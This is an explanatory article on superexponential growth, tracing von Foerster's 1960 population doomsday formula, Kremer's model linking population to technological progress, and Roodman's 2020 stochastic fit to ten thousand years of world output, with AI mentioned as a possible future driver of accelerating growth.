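# Superexponential growth in economic history, and whether AI could restart it

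## What is superexponential growth?

Superexponential growth is growth whose percentage rate rises as the quantity gets larger. The world economy seems to have grown this way over most of the last ten thousand years. Humanity's earliest doublings of output perhaps took millennia, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), a statistical study by David Roodman at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The doubling that ended in 2019 took nineteen years, although the acceleration had stopped in the twentieth century.

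Whether superexponential growth could resume is now largely a question about artificial intelligence, which Roodman considers the most plausible cause of any further great increase in output. People often conflate three claims: that growth accelerated in the past, that AI research could accelerate itself, and that world output would accelerate too if it did. Each needs its own evidence. The claim about the past is the oldest, and stating it requires only a few terms and one equation.

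### Constant and rising growth rates

Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. Its growth rate is the percentage by which it rises in a year. Its doubling time in years is about 70 divided by that percentage, so an economy growing at 3% doubles about every 23 years and one growing at 1% about every 70.

Output can rise because there are more workers, because there is more capital (such as machines and buildings), or because the same workers and capital produce more than before. Economists track the last of these with total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. It is the usual measure of technology. If a country's labour and capital both grow by 10% and its output grows by 15%, its TFP has risen by about 4.5%.

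An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another. If a 1% rise in the price of coffee cuts sales by 2%, the elasticity of sales to price is −2.

Growth is exponential when the growth rate stays the same. The standard example is output per person in the United States, which Roodman estimates has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. At that rate, output per person doubles roughly every 41 years and rises roughly thirtyfold over two centuries. The percentage hasn't changed along this trend, although growth can seem to be accelerating because the curve steepens on an ordinary chart, since 1.7% of a large number is more than 1.7% of a small one.

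Exponential growth also needs very little explanation. If two separate populations each grow at 2% a year, their combined population also grows at 2% a year, whether or not the two groups interact. If growth is superexponential, the merged population grows faster than either did alone, so anyone who proposes such a law must explain how people in a larger group benefit one another.

### The growth equation

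Write y for the size of the economy (or the population) and t for time. The standard equation for superexponential growth is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

where s is a constant that sets the overall pace. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, which is s·y^B. B is the scale effect: the percentage by which the growth rate rises when the level rises by 1%. It is therefore an elasticity, of growth to level. If B is zero, the growth rate is s forever and growth is exponential. If B is below zero, growth slows as the quantity gets larger. If B is above zero, growth is superexponential.

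Roodman's preferred estimate of B for GWP is 0.55. At that value, each doubling of GWP multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so an economy growing at 3% would grow at about 4.4% once it had doubled in size.

For any B other than zero, the equation has the solution

y = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

where y₀ is the starting level. The expression in brackets is the key to it. When B is positive, that expression starts at a positive number and falls in a straight line as time passes, so it must reach zero, and it does so at a date one can calculate. Raising a number to a negative power turns something close to zero into something enormous. As the bracket approaches zero, y goes to infinity. That date is the finite-time singularity, and it arrives after y₀^(−B)/(s·B) years. Since the growth rate at the start is s·y₀^B, this simplifies to a rule that needs no knowledge of s or y₀:

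years left = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

With B = 0.55 and growth of 3% a year, the singularity is 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years away. The first doubling takes about 19 years. By then the growth rate is 1.46 times higher, and the time left has shrunk to 68% of what it was. Each doubling therefore takes 68% as long as the one before, so the second takes about 13 years and the third about 9. Because the doubling times keep shrinking by this ratio, an infinite number of doublings fits into 61 years.

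| GWP, as a multiple of today's | Growth rate | Years from now | Years left to the singularity | Years from now if growth stayed at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 0 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.4% | 19 | 41 | 23 |
| 4 | 6.4% | 32 | 28 | 46 |
| 8 | 9.4% | 41 | 19 | 69 |
| 16 | 14% | 47 | 13 | 92 |
| 32 | 20% | 52 | 9 | 116 |
| 64 | just under 30% | 54 | 6 | 139 |

The two paths are hard to tell apart for the first two decades, and the accelerating economy first doubles only four years before the steady one. Most of the acceleration comes late. Growth reaches 30% a year, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, with about six years to go.

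The date is also sensitive to both inputs. Growth of 2% instead of 3% moves the singularity from 61 years away to 91, and a B of 0.3 instead of 0.55 moves it to 111. Some superexponential processes have no singularity at all. Roodman describes a model by the economist Ronald Lee in which population and technology can grow at ever higher rates without reaching infinity at a finite date, because the growth rate depends on the logarithm of the level, which rises far more slowly than a power of it. Acceleration in the historical record is therefore weaker evidence for a singularity than it may look, because whether the fitted curve has one depends on the form of equation chosen.

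### The forecast for Friday 13 November 2026

The best-known use of the equation is to model world population rather than economic output. In *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science*, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted it to 24 population estimates spanning about 2,000 years.

Earlier theorists had treated human populations much like any others. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025) compare the alternatives in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*. In 1798, Thomas Malthus assumed a constant growth rate. Pierre-François Verhulst later assumed that the rate falls as the population fills its environment, so growth follows an S-shaped curve and levels off. Von Foerster's group assumed that the rate rises with population size. They reasoned that people, unlike fruit flies, communicate and form coalitions, so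 a larger population gets better at producing what it needs and protecting itself from hazards.

They estimated B at about 1 from the data, as the mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* With B at 1, population equals a constant divided by the number of years left. This curve is a hyperbola, which is why many writers speak of "hyperbolic growth". *End of the world in 2026?*, from Physics of Risk, reports a growth coefficient from the paper that implies a constant of roughly 180 billion. The formula gives about 2.7 billion people for late 1960, with 66 years left, and more than 25 billion for 2020.

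The fitted singularity fell at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.50 years, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. The decimal corresponds to mid-November, but an eleven-year window is too wide to identify a particular day, and the one in the paper's title happened to be both a Friday the 13th and von Foerster's birthday. It is unclear how seriously he meant the prediction. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, reports from von Foerster's archive that he had trained as a magician, and that the authors first planned to have humanity "choke" to death before settling on "squeezed". Yet von Foerster defended the mathematics at length against critics, and the paper made the sober recommendation to halve the global birth rate.

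Demographers disliked the forecast. Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* in 1962 that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability" (quoted in The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, 2026). But it held up longer than he expected. In an October 2026 essay for *Science*, the economist Javier Birchenall of the University of California, Santa Barbara, says the formula consistently outperformed conventional projections, which kept underestimating population growth through the 1960s and 1970s (quoted in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity*, 2026). *Science* also ran follow-ups, including "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975 and Stuart Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987 (both listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*).

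Writers disagree slightly about when the formula failed. MacEachern says population began to fall behind the formula around 1993, in an article that also appeared as SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). Willms says population was still ahead in 1994, and the comparison at Physics of Risk shows the split at around 2000. Such differences are to be expected when two curves cross at a shallow angle and the population figures are estimates.

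The growth rate is more revealing because it left the formula's path much earlier. When B is 1, the growth rate at any moment should equal one divided by the years left. In 1963, with nearly 64 years left, that was about 1.6%. The actual rate that year was about 2.3%, as IBTimes UK reports, and it was the highest on record. It then fell as birth rates came down, while the formula's rate kept rising, passing 2.3% around 1983 and reaching about 3% by 1993. As the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." The population still stayed close to the curve for three decades after growth stopped accelerating, because growth in the 1960s had been far enough above the formula's rate to offset the slower growth that followed. So for much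 of that time, the formula's accurate population forecasts were not evidence that growth was still speeding up.

When the day came, the world held about 8.3 billion people, less than a third of the formula's figure for 2020. The Complexity Science Hub had scheduled its *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* in Vienna for that date to discuss the sense and nonsense in such predictions. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), Birchenall told ABC News that the paper was a provocative warning about exceptional growth, not a literal prophecy. The demographer Peter McDonald added that fertility is hard to predict more than about ten years ahead, a difficulty that applies to the professionals' forecasts as well as von Foerster's.

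### What a singularity in an equation means

No population or economy can be infinite, so an equation that sends one to infinity on a given date must stop describing the world before then. For population, with B at 1, each doubling takes half of the time left, so once less than eighteen months remain, the next doubling would take less than nine months, which is shorter than a pregnancy. Critics made this objection early on. On von Foerster's own assumptions, his equation could not have held past the middle of 2025, whatever people had chosen to do.

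But the equation could fail well before the singularity date, which is only the latest possible time of failure. It treats s and B as constant at every level of y, whereas the data can only support this over the range of levels that people have lived through. Population growth stopped accelerating when parents began having fewer children, not because the world had reached a biological ceiling. There were then a little over three billion people, and the singularity date was still more than sixty years away.

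This is close to Birchenall's diagnosis. In *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, a report in the Austrian newspaper Tiroler Tageszeitung, he finds no fault with von Foerster's mathematics but says von Foerster wrongly treated temporary demographic changes as timeless universal laws. He points out that an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated the Neolithic trend would have expected today's population by the year 1000. He also makes a mock doomsday prediction by applying Japan's current population loss of 0.77% a year to the whole planet until nobody is left. He is similarly cautious about AI, and thinks current rates of progress may be real and important without leading to endlessly accelerating growth.

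A fitted singularity may still carry information. Roodman does not expect output to become infinite, but he takes the singularity in his own GWP model as a sign that output might rise enormously, or might collapse if growth undermines some resource it depends on. In either case, the system is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, holds a similar view of the 1960 paper. He told the Austrian press that nobody could have expected the formula to work as a forecast, given the limits on how many children a woman can bear. But he thinks its remarkable fit to the population record from about 1600 to the mid-twentieth century may reflect a real feedback, in which more people produce more knowledge, which keeps more people alive.

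## Why would growth speed up as the world economy grows?

A larger population speeds up growth, and doesn't merely add output, only if one person's discovery benefits everyone else. Every farmer in the world can use the same plough design at the same time. Economists call the design nonrival, because one person's use of it leaves no less for others. Most goods, including the plough itself, have to be divided among their users, so a village twice the size needs twice as many ploughs.

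### Nonrivalry and increasing returns

The economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this property in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), and later shared the Nobel Prize for it. He contrasts a design with the ability to add, which costs as much to teach to a second person as to the first and is lost when the person who has it dies. A design costs almost nothing to copy compared with creating it, and people can still use it after its creator dies.

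His main example is a firm that makes disk drives. It spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. The firm can double its output by building a second factory and hiring another 100 workers, without designing the drive again. If it had also spent twice as many hours on the design, and had come up with a 30-megabyte drive that the same kind of factory could make, then doubling every input would have tripled the total storage it produced, to 200,000 drives of 30 megabytes each.

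Let F(A, X) be output, where A is the stock of ideas and X is all the rival inputs, such as workers, machines and materials. Doubling the rival inputs, by building an identical second factory, doubles output, so F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X). If better ideas raise output, then doubling both the ideas and the rival inputs more than doubles it, so F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X). Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

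Charles Jones (2019) points out in *Paul Romer* that an extra computer makes one worker more productive, whereas the code for the first spreadsheet could help any number of workers. Output per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas rather than ideas per person. If a larger population finds more ideas, everyone in it can be better off.

Romer doubted that population was the right measure of scale. In his model, growth depends on human capital, meaning people's education and training, and a country with too little of it may not grow at all. This seriously limits what population can explain about differences between countries today. But population is the only measure of potential inventors for which we have even rough estimates going back many thousands of years.

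### Kremer's model

Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined nonrivalry with Malthus's view that technology limits population. His simplest model starts with an equation for output:

Y = A·P^α·T^(1−α)

Here A is technology, P is population (which is also the workforce) and T is land. The exponent α is the percentage by which output rises when labour rises by 1%. Land is fixed, so Kremer sets T to 1. Dividing by P then gives

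income per person = A / P^(1−α)

Kremer suggests one third as a generous estimate of land's share of output, 1−α. With that share and unchanged technology, a population eight times as large would have half the income per person, because each worker would have less land.

The Malthusian part is that population grows when income is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. That level need not be bare physical subsistence, but income always returns to it, so P^(1−α) has to rise in step with A. With α at two-thirds, population rises with the cube of technology. Doubling technology supports eight times as many people, all as poor as before. In growth rates,

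growth rate of P = (growth rate of A) / (1−α)

Kremer then assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many other people there are. Twice as many people have twice as many ideas, and because ideas are nonrival, each one improves the technology that everybody uses:

growth rate of A = g·P

where g is research productivity per person. Putting this into the previous equation gives

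growth rate of P = g·P / (1−α)

So the growth rate of population is proportional to population. This is superexponential growth with a scale effect (B) of exactly 1, close to the value von Foerster's group estimated without an economic model.

There is separate evidence that people stayed poor as technology improved. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared pre-industrial societies and found that better technology led to larger populations but not to significantly richer ones. Living standards seem to have risen very little for thousands of years and then dramatically in less than two centuries. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, reproduced this pattern with a later model of the same family.

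Kremer's model, in which population drives technology, applies to the world as a whole, or to regions that have no contact with one another. The most populous countries need not be the most advanced, Kremer argues, because ideas cross borders. Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but it is rich because its skills and institutions let it use inventions from all over the world.

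Crowding might also make people poorer and so less inventive. But if land earns a third of total income, a population increase that wasn't caused by better technology would slow technological progress only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income per person. In the long run, population grows because technology has improved, so income per person doesn't fall as population rises.

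### When ideas get harder to find

In the simple model, a population of constant size improves technology by the same percentage every year, forever. Kremer relaxes this with a more general equation that Charles Jones had proposed:

growth rate of A = g·P^λ·A^(−β)

The idea production function relates the pace of technological progress to research effort and existing technology. Its exponent λ describes how the number of people affects that pace. If λ is 1, twice as many people make progress twice as fast. It is below 1 if people often duplicate one another's work, and above 1 if they gain enough from specialising and exchanging ideas, as the economist Simon Kuznets thought they did in cities.

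The exponent β measures how much harder ideas get to find as technology advances. If β is 0, they get no harder, and the equation reduces to the simple one. If β is 1, a given population adds the same absolute amount to technology each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. If β is negative, each advance speeds up the next.

As long as income per person stays the same, A rises in proportion to P^(1−α). A^(−β) is then proportional to P^(−β(1−α)), and multiplying this by P^λ gives the scale effect:

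B = λ − β(1−α)

A larger population has more inventors, so technology improves faster. If the population is 1% larger, technology's growth rate is about λ% higher (not λ percentage points). But when land is fixed, feeding 1% more people takes about (1−α)% better technology, where 1−α is land's share of output. Better technology also makes the next ideas harder to find, and each 1% improvement lowers the growth rate by about β%. Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β(1−α).

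Growth can keep accelerating even if ideas get much harder to find, because a small improvement in technology supports many more inventors. With λ at 1 and α at two-thirds, a 26% improvement doubles the population. The scale effect, B, is then two-thirds when β is 1, and it stays positive until β reaches 3. If Kremer adds capital to the model and sets land's share at a tenth, a β of 1 lowers B only to 0.9.

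The population record can at best determine B, not λ and β separately. Kremer gives the extreme case where λ is 0 and β is −3. Population would then have no effect on technology, but B would still be 1 because technology would accelerate by itself. He rules this out with modern data. Technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War, so with these values its growth rate should have risen eightfold, but nothing like that happened. If β is not negative and B has been about 1, λ must be about 1 or more.

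### The population record

To test the model, Kremer collected 37 estimates of world population from 1,000,000 BCE to 1980. The earlier estimates rest on archaeology and the later ones on sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses. He regressed the average population growth rate between each date and the next on the population at the first date. If technology improved at a steady pace regardless of population, he should have found no relationship.

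He found that each additional billion people was associated with an extra 0.524 percentage points of annual growth (standard error 0.026). Population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The intercept was indistinguishable from zero, as the model requires. The table compares some of his data with this slope.

| Date | Population (millions) | Annual growth until the next estimate | Growth at 0.524% per billion people |
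|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 0.034% | 0.003% |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.45% | 0.38% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The fit is much better for recent centuries than for ancient ones. Growth after 5000 BCE was about thirteen times what the slope implies, but the gap is only three hundredths of a percentage point, so it barely affects the regression. Kremer acknowledges that the end of the sample drives the result. When he gave more weight to longer periods, the slope hardly changed (0.504), but the share of variation explained fell to 62%. Three other sets of population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

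Growth was already accelerating before the Industrial Revolution. On Kremer's figures, population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% a year over the next ten thousand years, and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600. When he estimated B instead of assuming that it was 1, he got values from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the weighting and on whether he included the years after 1960. He advised taking these estimates "with a grain of salt". Roodman later used a different statistical method and got a value about half as large for population.

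Random errors in the population estimates would bias the regression against Kremer's model. If an estimate is too low, growth over the following period looks too high, which makes small populations seem to grow faster than they did. Systematic errors are a greater worry, and it is also unclear whether anyone can estimate ancient populations accurately enough for this regression.

Even with perfect data, the regression could not show that population caused the acceleration. Kremer tried using the calendar year instead of population, and it explained almost none of the variation in growth, because growth rose far faster than the date did. But some exponential functions of the date fit as well as population does, so the real cause could be another variable that grew exponentially. Kremer doubts there is an obvious economic candidate.

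It is also hard to separate the effect of population from that of output, because income per person hardly changed for most of history and the two rose together. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* estimates that each doubling of GWP went with a growth rate 41% to 68% higher, which corresponds to a B of 0.5 to 0.75. It leaves open whether the size of the economy or the number of people was responsible. The answer makes a great difference to what happens when population stops growing.

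### Regions cut off by the sea

Kremer's other test compares regions instead of dates. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the sea and flooded the land bridges between several regions. These regions had similar technology at the time, and Kremer assumes that their populations were roughly proportional to their land area. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology when Europeans re-established contact after 1492.

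| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

As predicted, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by population. The Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas had agriculture, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked several mainland tools, including the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Four regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so if technology were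 unrelated to population, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

This evidence helps fill a gap in the regression, which can't rule out that technology simply accelerated with time. If it had, it should have accelerated in Tasmania too. But the comparison rests on five cases at most. Larger landmasses also tend to have more kinds of climate and more plants and animals that people can domesticate, and the odds don't account for these differences.

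The model also predicts the order of the regions' population densities much better than the densities themselves. Kremer chose the strength of the population effect so that the model matched the Old World's density in 1500. The model then gave 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimate, although it correctly implied that density in Australia and Tasmania would barely rise. The effect he needed was more than six times as strong as the one in his regression. At that strength, the Old World of 1500 would have been growing at about 1.4% a year and only 73 years from a singularity. Kremer suggests several possible reasons for the mismatch, such as errors in the starting population and the inclusion of sub-Saharan Africa in the Old World despite very limited contact across the Sahara. The test is reasonable evidence that isolation and small populations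 held technology back, but it is a poor guide to the size of B.

### Why steady growth is a special case

In the simple model, population adjusts instantly to technology. Population cannot keep up forever, because technology grows ever faster and people can only have so many children. Once population falls behind, income per person rises. Kremer's fuller model adds that as income rises, population growth speeds up in poor societies and slows in rich ones. Population growth therefore eventually slows, even without famine, because people become richer and have fewer children.

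Suppose that population then grows at a constant rate n, whatever happens to output. If β is above zero, technology settles into steady growth:

long-run growth rate of A = λn/β

If technology grew faster than this, the difficulty of finding ideas would rise faster than the number of inventors, and progress would slow. If it grew more slowly, progress would speed up. In this theory, called semi-endogenous growth, lasting growth needs ever more researchers. The same idea production function gives accelerating growth when output determines population and steady growth when it doesn't. Kremer found parameter values that would produce both. With λ at 1.2, β at 0.6 and α at two-thirds, B is 1 in the Malthusian past, and population growth of 1% a year produces technological growth of 2% in the modern economy.

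Roodman shows that the contrast holds much more widely. In his model, output depends on technology, capital, population and human capital. Society reinvests part of its output in each, and each depreciates. When every input depends on output in this way, growth almost always either dies away or accelerates. Steady growth requires an exact balance, such as λ = β(1−α) in Kremer's model, which makes B zero.

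Roodman illustrates this with two simulated economies that follow identical equations. Population starts at 1 in both, while the other inputs start at 0.03117 in one and 0.03107 in the other. The first economy stays almost static for a very long time and then explodes around 1800, a date set by Roodman's choice of starting values. The second never escapes poverty because depreciation outpaces reinvestment.

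Textbook growth theory gets steady growth by assumption. In the standard model, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, some inputs grow at constant rates for reasons outside the model. Romer's 1990 model likewise holds the stock of human capital fixed. If everything else depends on output, making ideas harder to find is not enough to keep growth steady. In Roodman's main example, growth can still accelerate unless a doubling of technology makes each unit of research spending more than 500 times less effective at advancing technology further.

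This mathematical result applies to the real economy only if output still determines all the important inputs. In rich countries, higher output no longer brings faster population growth. Roodman also uses fixed rules for how much output society reinvests in each input, and he concedes that such rules become less realistic when an economy is changing rapidly. Acceleration also doesn't have to continue once it starts. In another of his simulations, economic activity uses up natural resources, and the boom ends with output collapsing to zero.

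### Acceleration without a singularity

Ronald Lee's 1988 model, which Kremer adapted, has much the same loop between population and technology. Lee drew on the economist Ester Boserup's argument that people adopt new technology when their numbers outgrow the old one. Kremer objects that on this view rising incomes should have reduced the effort to invent, whereas income and the pace of invention rose together. For the long-run path, though, the logarithms in Lee's equations matter more. With a single variable y, the equation would be

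growth rate of y = b·ln(y) + c

where b and c are constants. In Kremer's model each doubling of y multiplies the growth rate by a fixed factor, but here it only adds a fixed amount. Take again the economy whose growth rises from 3% to 4.4% a year over its first doubling, and which reaches infinity in about 61 years with Roodman's B of 0.55. With Lee's form, the next three doublings bring growth only to 5.8%, 7.2% and 8.6%. After 61 years that economy is about 35 times its original size and is growing at about 10% a year.

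In this example, the economy's growth rate rises exponentially, doubling about every 35 years, but the economy never reaches infinite size because its doubling times shrink too slowly. They fall roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of that series grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings would take infinitely long.

Kremer's population figures fit better with the idea that each doubling of population multiplies the growth rate than with the idea that it adds a fixed amount. Between 5000 BCE and 1500, population doubled more than six times while its growth rate rose by about 0.2 percentage points. Between 1500 and 1960, population doubled fewer than three times, but the growth rate rose by about 1.8 points. However, Lee's full model has separate equations for population and technology, which gives it more freedom to fit such a pattern. Much of the later rise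 may also be due to one event, the Industrial Revolution.

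## How did Roodman model ten thousand years of world output?

Kremer tested his theory on population because he had no estimates of world output over a comparable span. The economist Brad De Long published the first such estimates in 1998. Roodman built a new series in 2020 and fitted an equation to it that combines superexponential growth with random shocks. In his preferred version, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. But since the 1980s the world economy has grown more slowly than the equation implies, and the gap has widened.

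### Inside and outside views

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished two ways to make a forecast. To predict how long a building project will take, someone using the inside view estimates the time for each stage and adds up the estimates, while someone using the outside view looks at how long similar projects took. Kahneman and Tversky found that people forecast more accurately when they supplement the inside view with the outside view.

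Roodman begins with an inside view of the world economy. Output per person in the United States has grown at a steady 1.7% a year for two centuries. Poorer countries can grow faster while they catch up, but then they slow down, as Japan did. World population is growing at about 1% a year, and that rate falls to 0.7% by 2100 even in the United Nations' high projection. Together these trends suggest GWP growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

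For his outside view, Roodman ignores all of this and looks at how the growth rate has changed with the size of the economy. He claims only that a conflict between the outside and inside views might be informative, not that the outside view should replace the inside one. The method is weaker here than for a builder, who can look up hundreds of finished projects. There is only one world economy, so the "similar cases" are earlier stages of it.

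### The data series

GWP is population multiplied by income per person, and Roodman estimated each separately. His population figures for 10,000 BCE to 1400 come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History*. Three older figures, going back to 1 million BCE, come from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey. For later centuries he used figures from the economic historian Angus Maddison, and then from the United Nations.

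Maddison also estimated income per person for the years 1 and 1000 and at intervals from 1500 onwards. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, Roodman assumed $400 a year in 1990 dollars, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Four million people at $400 each gives a GWP of $1.6 billion.

| Date | Population (millions) | Income per person | GWP (billions) | Average annual growth until the next date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
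| 10,000 BCE | 4 | $400 | $1.6 | 0.04% |
| 1 CE | 168 | $467 | $78 | 0.04% |
| 1000 | 265 | $453 | $120 | 0.17% |
| 1500 | 438 | $625 | $274 | 0.31% |
| 1820 | 1,042 | $712 | $741 | 1.4% |
| 1913 | 1,793 | $1,543 | $2,767 | 1.8% |
| 1950 | 2,528 | $2,104 | $5,318 | 3.9% |
| 2019 | 7,620 | $9,663 | $73,640 | |

Between the dates that Maddison covered, Roodman assumed that income per person rose in step with population. From 10,000 BCE to 1 CE, for example, population doubled about 5.4 times and income per person rose from $400 to $467. By 1000 BCE, population had gone through about two-thirds of those doublings, so he put income about two-thirds of the way up, at $444.

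This rule supplies 18 of the 21 income figures between 10,000 BCE and 1400, so the early part of the series adds little information to the population estimates. Between 10,000 BCE and 1500, population rose about 110-fold while income per person rose by 56%. The rule can also get short periods wrong. In Roodman's series, income per person falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think Europeans who survived the Black Death became richer.

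The population estimates are rough too. Published figures rarely differ by more than 30%, but scholars have long copied and adjusted one another's numbers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Roodman took his estimates of the possible error from HYDE, a historical database that climate modellers use. They are 100% in 10,000 BCE, 75% in 1 CE, 25% in 1700 and 1% in 2000. He weighted his data accordingly, so the oldest estimates count about a third as much as the newest.

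### Growth with random shocks

Growth has not risen smoothly. On Roodman's figures, GWP grew by about 0.13% a year in the last millennium BCE but by only 0.04% a year in the next one. His model allows for such setbacks by adding two terms to the standard superexponential equation:

growth rate of Y = s·Y^B + δ + random shock

Y is GWP. The first term is the scale effect, which here represents the reinvestment of output. The second term, δ, is usually negative and represents depreciation, as when machines wear out or people forget skills. Multiplying the first two terms by Y gives the yearly change in output, s·Y^(1+B) + δY.

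The shocks stand for events such as epidemics and unexpected inventions. They arrive continuously and independently of one another, but their effects last because each one changes the level of output, on which later growth depends. For example, an economy growing at 3% a year with a B of 0.55 is 61 years from its singularity. If an invention suddenly raises output by 10%, growth rises to about 3.2% and the singularity comes about three years sooner. If a plague cuts output by 10%, the singularity comes nearly four years later.

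One equation can therefore produce very different histories. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language account of the research, shows twenty simulated histories that all start from the actual GWP of 10,000 BCE. One reaches infinity by 3000 BCE, and others still haven't by 5000 CE.

The typical size of a shock to the growth rate is σ·Y^(B/2), where σ is a constant, so if B is positive, shocks get larger as the economy grows. Roodman chose this form because it lets him calculate the probability of any future level of output with an exact formula, which he adapted from financial models of interest rates. He concedes that this form may misstate how random economic history has been.

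### Why not use Kremer's method?

Kremer's regression adds a single random error to each period's growth, however long the period. If this were exactly right for periods of five years, it would be wrong for periods of ten, because a shock in the first five years would change the population, and therefore the growth rate, in the second five. The problem is serious for a series whose first two dates are 5,000 years apart and whose last two are nine years apart.

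Roodman's equation describes growth from instant to instant, so it applies consistently to periods of any length. Given output at one date, it yields a probability distribution for output at the next. He then used maximum likelihood to estimate s, B, δ and σ, finding the values that make the observed series most probable.

To compare maximum likelihood with Kremer's method, he generated 10,000 artificial histories from his fitted model, in which B was 0.552. He sampled each history at 36 dates with the same relative spacing as the real data, and used both methods to estimate B. The maximum-likelihood estimates were right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The estimates from Kremer's method were 0.019 too high on average, with a standard deviation of 0.136.

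As Roodman says, maximum likelihood was bound to perform best, because the artificial histories came from the same model that the method assumes. The exercise measures how much precision the method adds if that model is right, but it can't show whether it is.

### The estimates

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the data. Two begin in 1 million BCE and two in 10,000 BCE. For the years after 1950, he used either every annual figure or roughly one per decade. The last column of the table is calculated from the rule that growth equals 1 / (B × years left), which ignores the random shocks.

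| Data | Observations | B (standard error) | Median singularity date (standard error in years) | Implied growth in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 100 | 0.518 (0.028) | 2060 (9) | 4.7% |
| From 1 million BCE, by decade after 1950 | 38 | 0.630 (0.041) | 2041 (7) | 7.2% |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 97 | 0.429 (0.042) | 2073 (14) | 4.3% |
| From 10,000 BCE, by decade after 1950 (preferred) | 35 | 0.552 (0.049) | 2047 (8) | 6.5% |

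He mildly prefers the last version. It leaves out the period before language, when inventions may have spread no faster than their inventors' descendants. It also avoids a problem with annual data. Economies tend to slow down after a boom and recover after a slump, which in annual figures can look like evidence that larger economies grow more slowly. This would bias B downwards.

The median dates span 32 years across the four versions, and annual data move the singularity back by about two decades. Annual data also bring the model closer to recent growth, but all four versions still imply growth that is too fast, and the preferred one is among the worst. GWP grew by 2.9% in 2019 and by an average of 3.6% a year from 2010 to 2019.

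In every version, a statistical test firmly rejects exponential growth at a single constant rate over the whole period. There could still have been several periods of exponential growth, each faster than the last, as the economist Robin Hanson has proposed.

Under further assumptions, B also indicates whether ideas have become harder to find. Its value of 0.55 implies that a doubling of technology makes each unit of research spending about 15% more effective, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Roodman also adapts a calculation by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues for the United States between 1930 and 2015. His version suggests that a doubling of technology cuts the effectiveness of research spending to about an eighth. He concludes that ideas may have become harder to find recently, with no clear trend over the longer run. But the estimate based on B assumes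 that output still drives population growth, which is doubtful for the twentieth century.

### A probability of 10⁻⁶⁹

Roodman hoped that random shocks would make the singularity possible rather than inevitable, but it remained almost certain. In the preferred version of the model, the probability that output never becomes infinite, starting from its 2019 level, is about 10⁻⁶⁹.

The number is so small because shocks could prevent the singularity only by undoing almost all of economic history. Below a certain level of output, depreciation outweighs reinvestment and the economy tends to shrink. The model puts that level at about $69 million a year, and GWP in 2019 was about a million times higher. A run of bad luck could delay the singularity by decades without reducing output to anywhere near that level.

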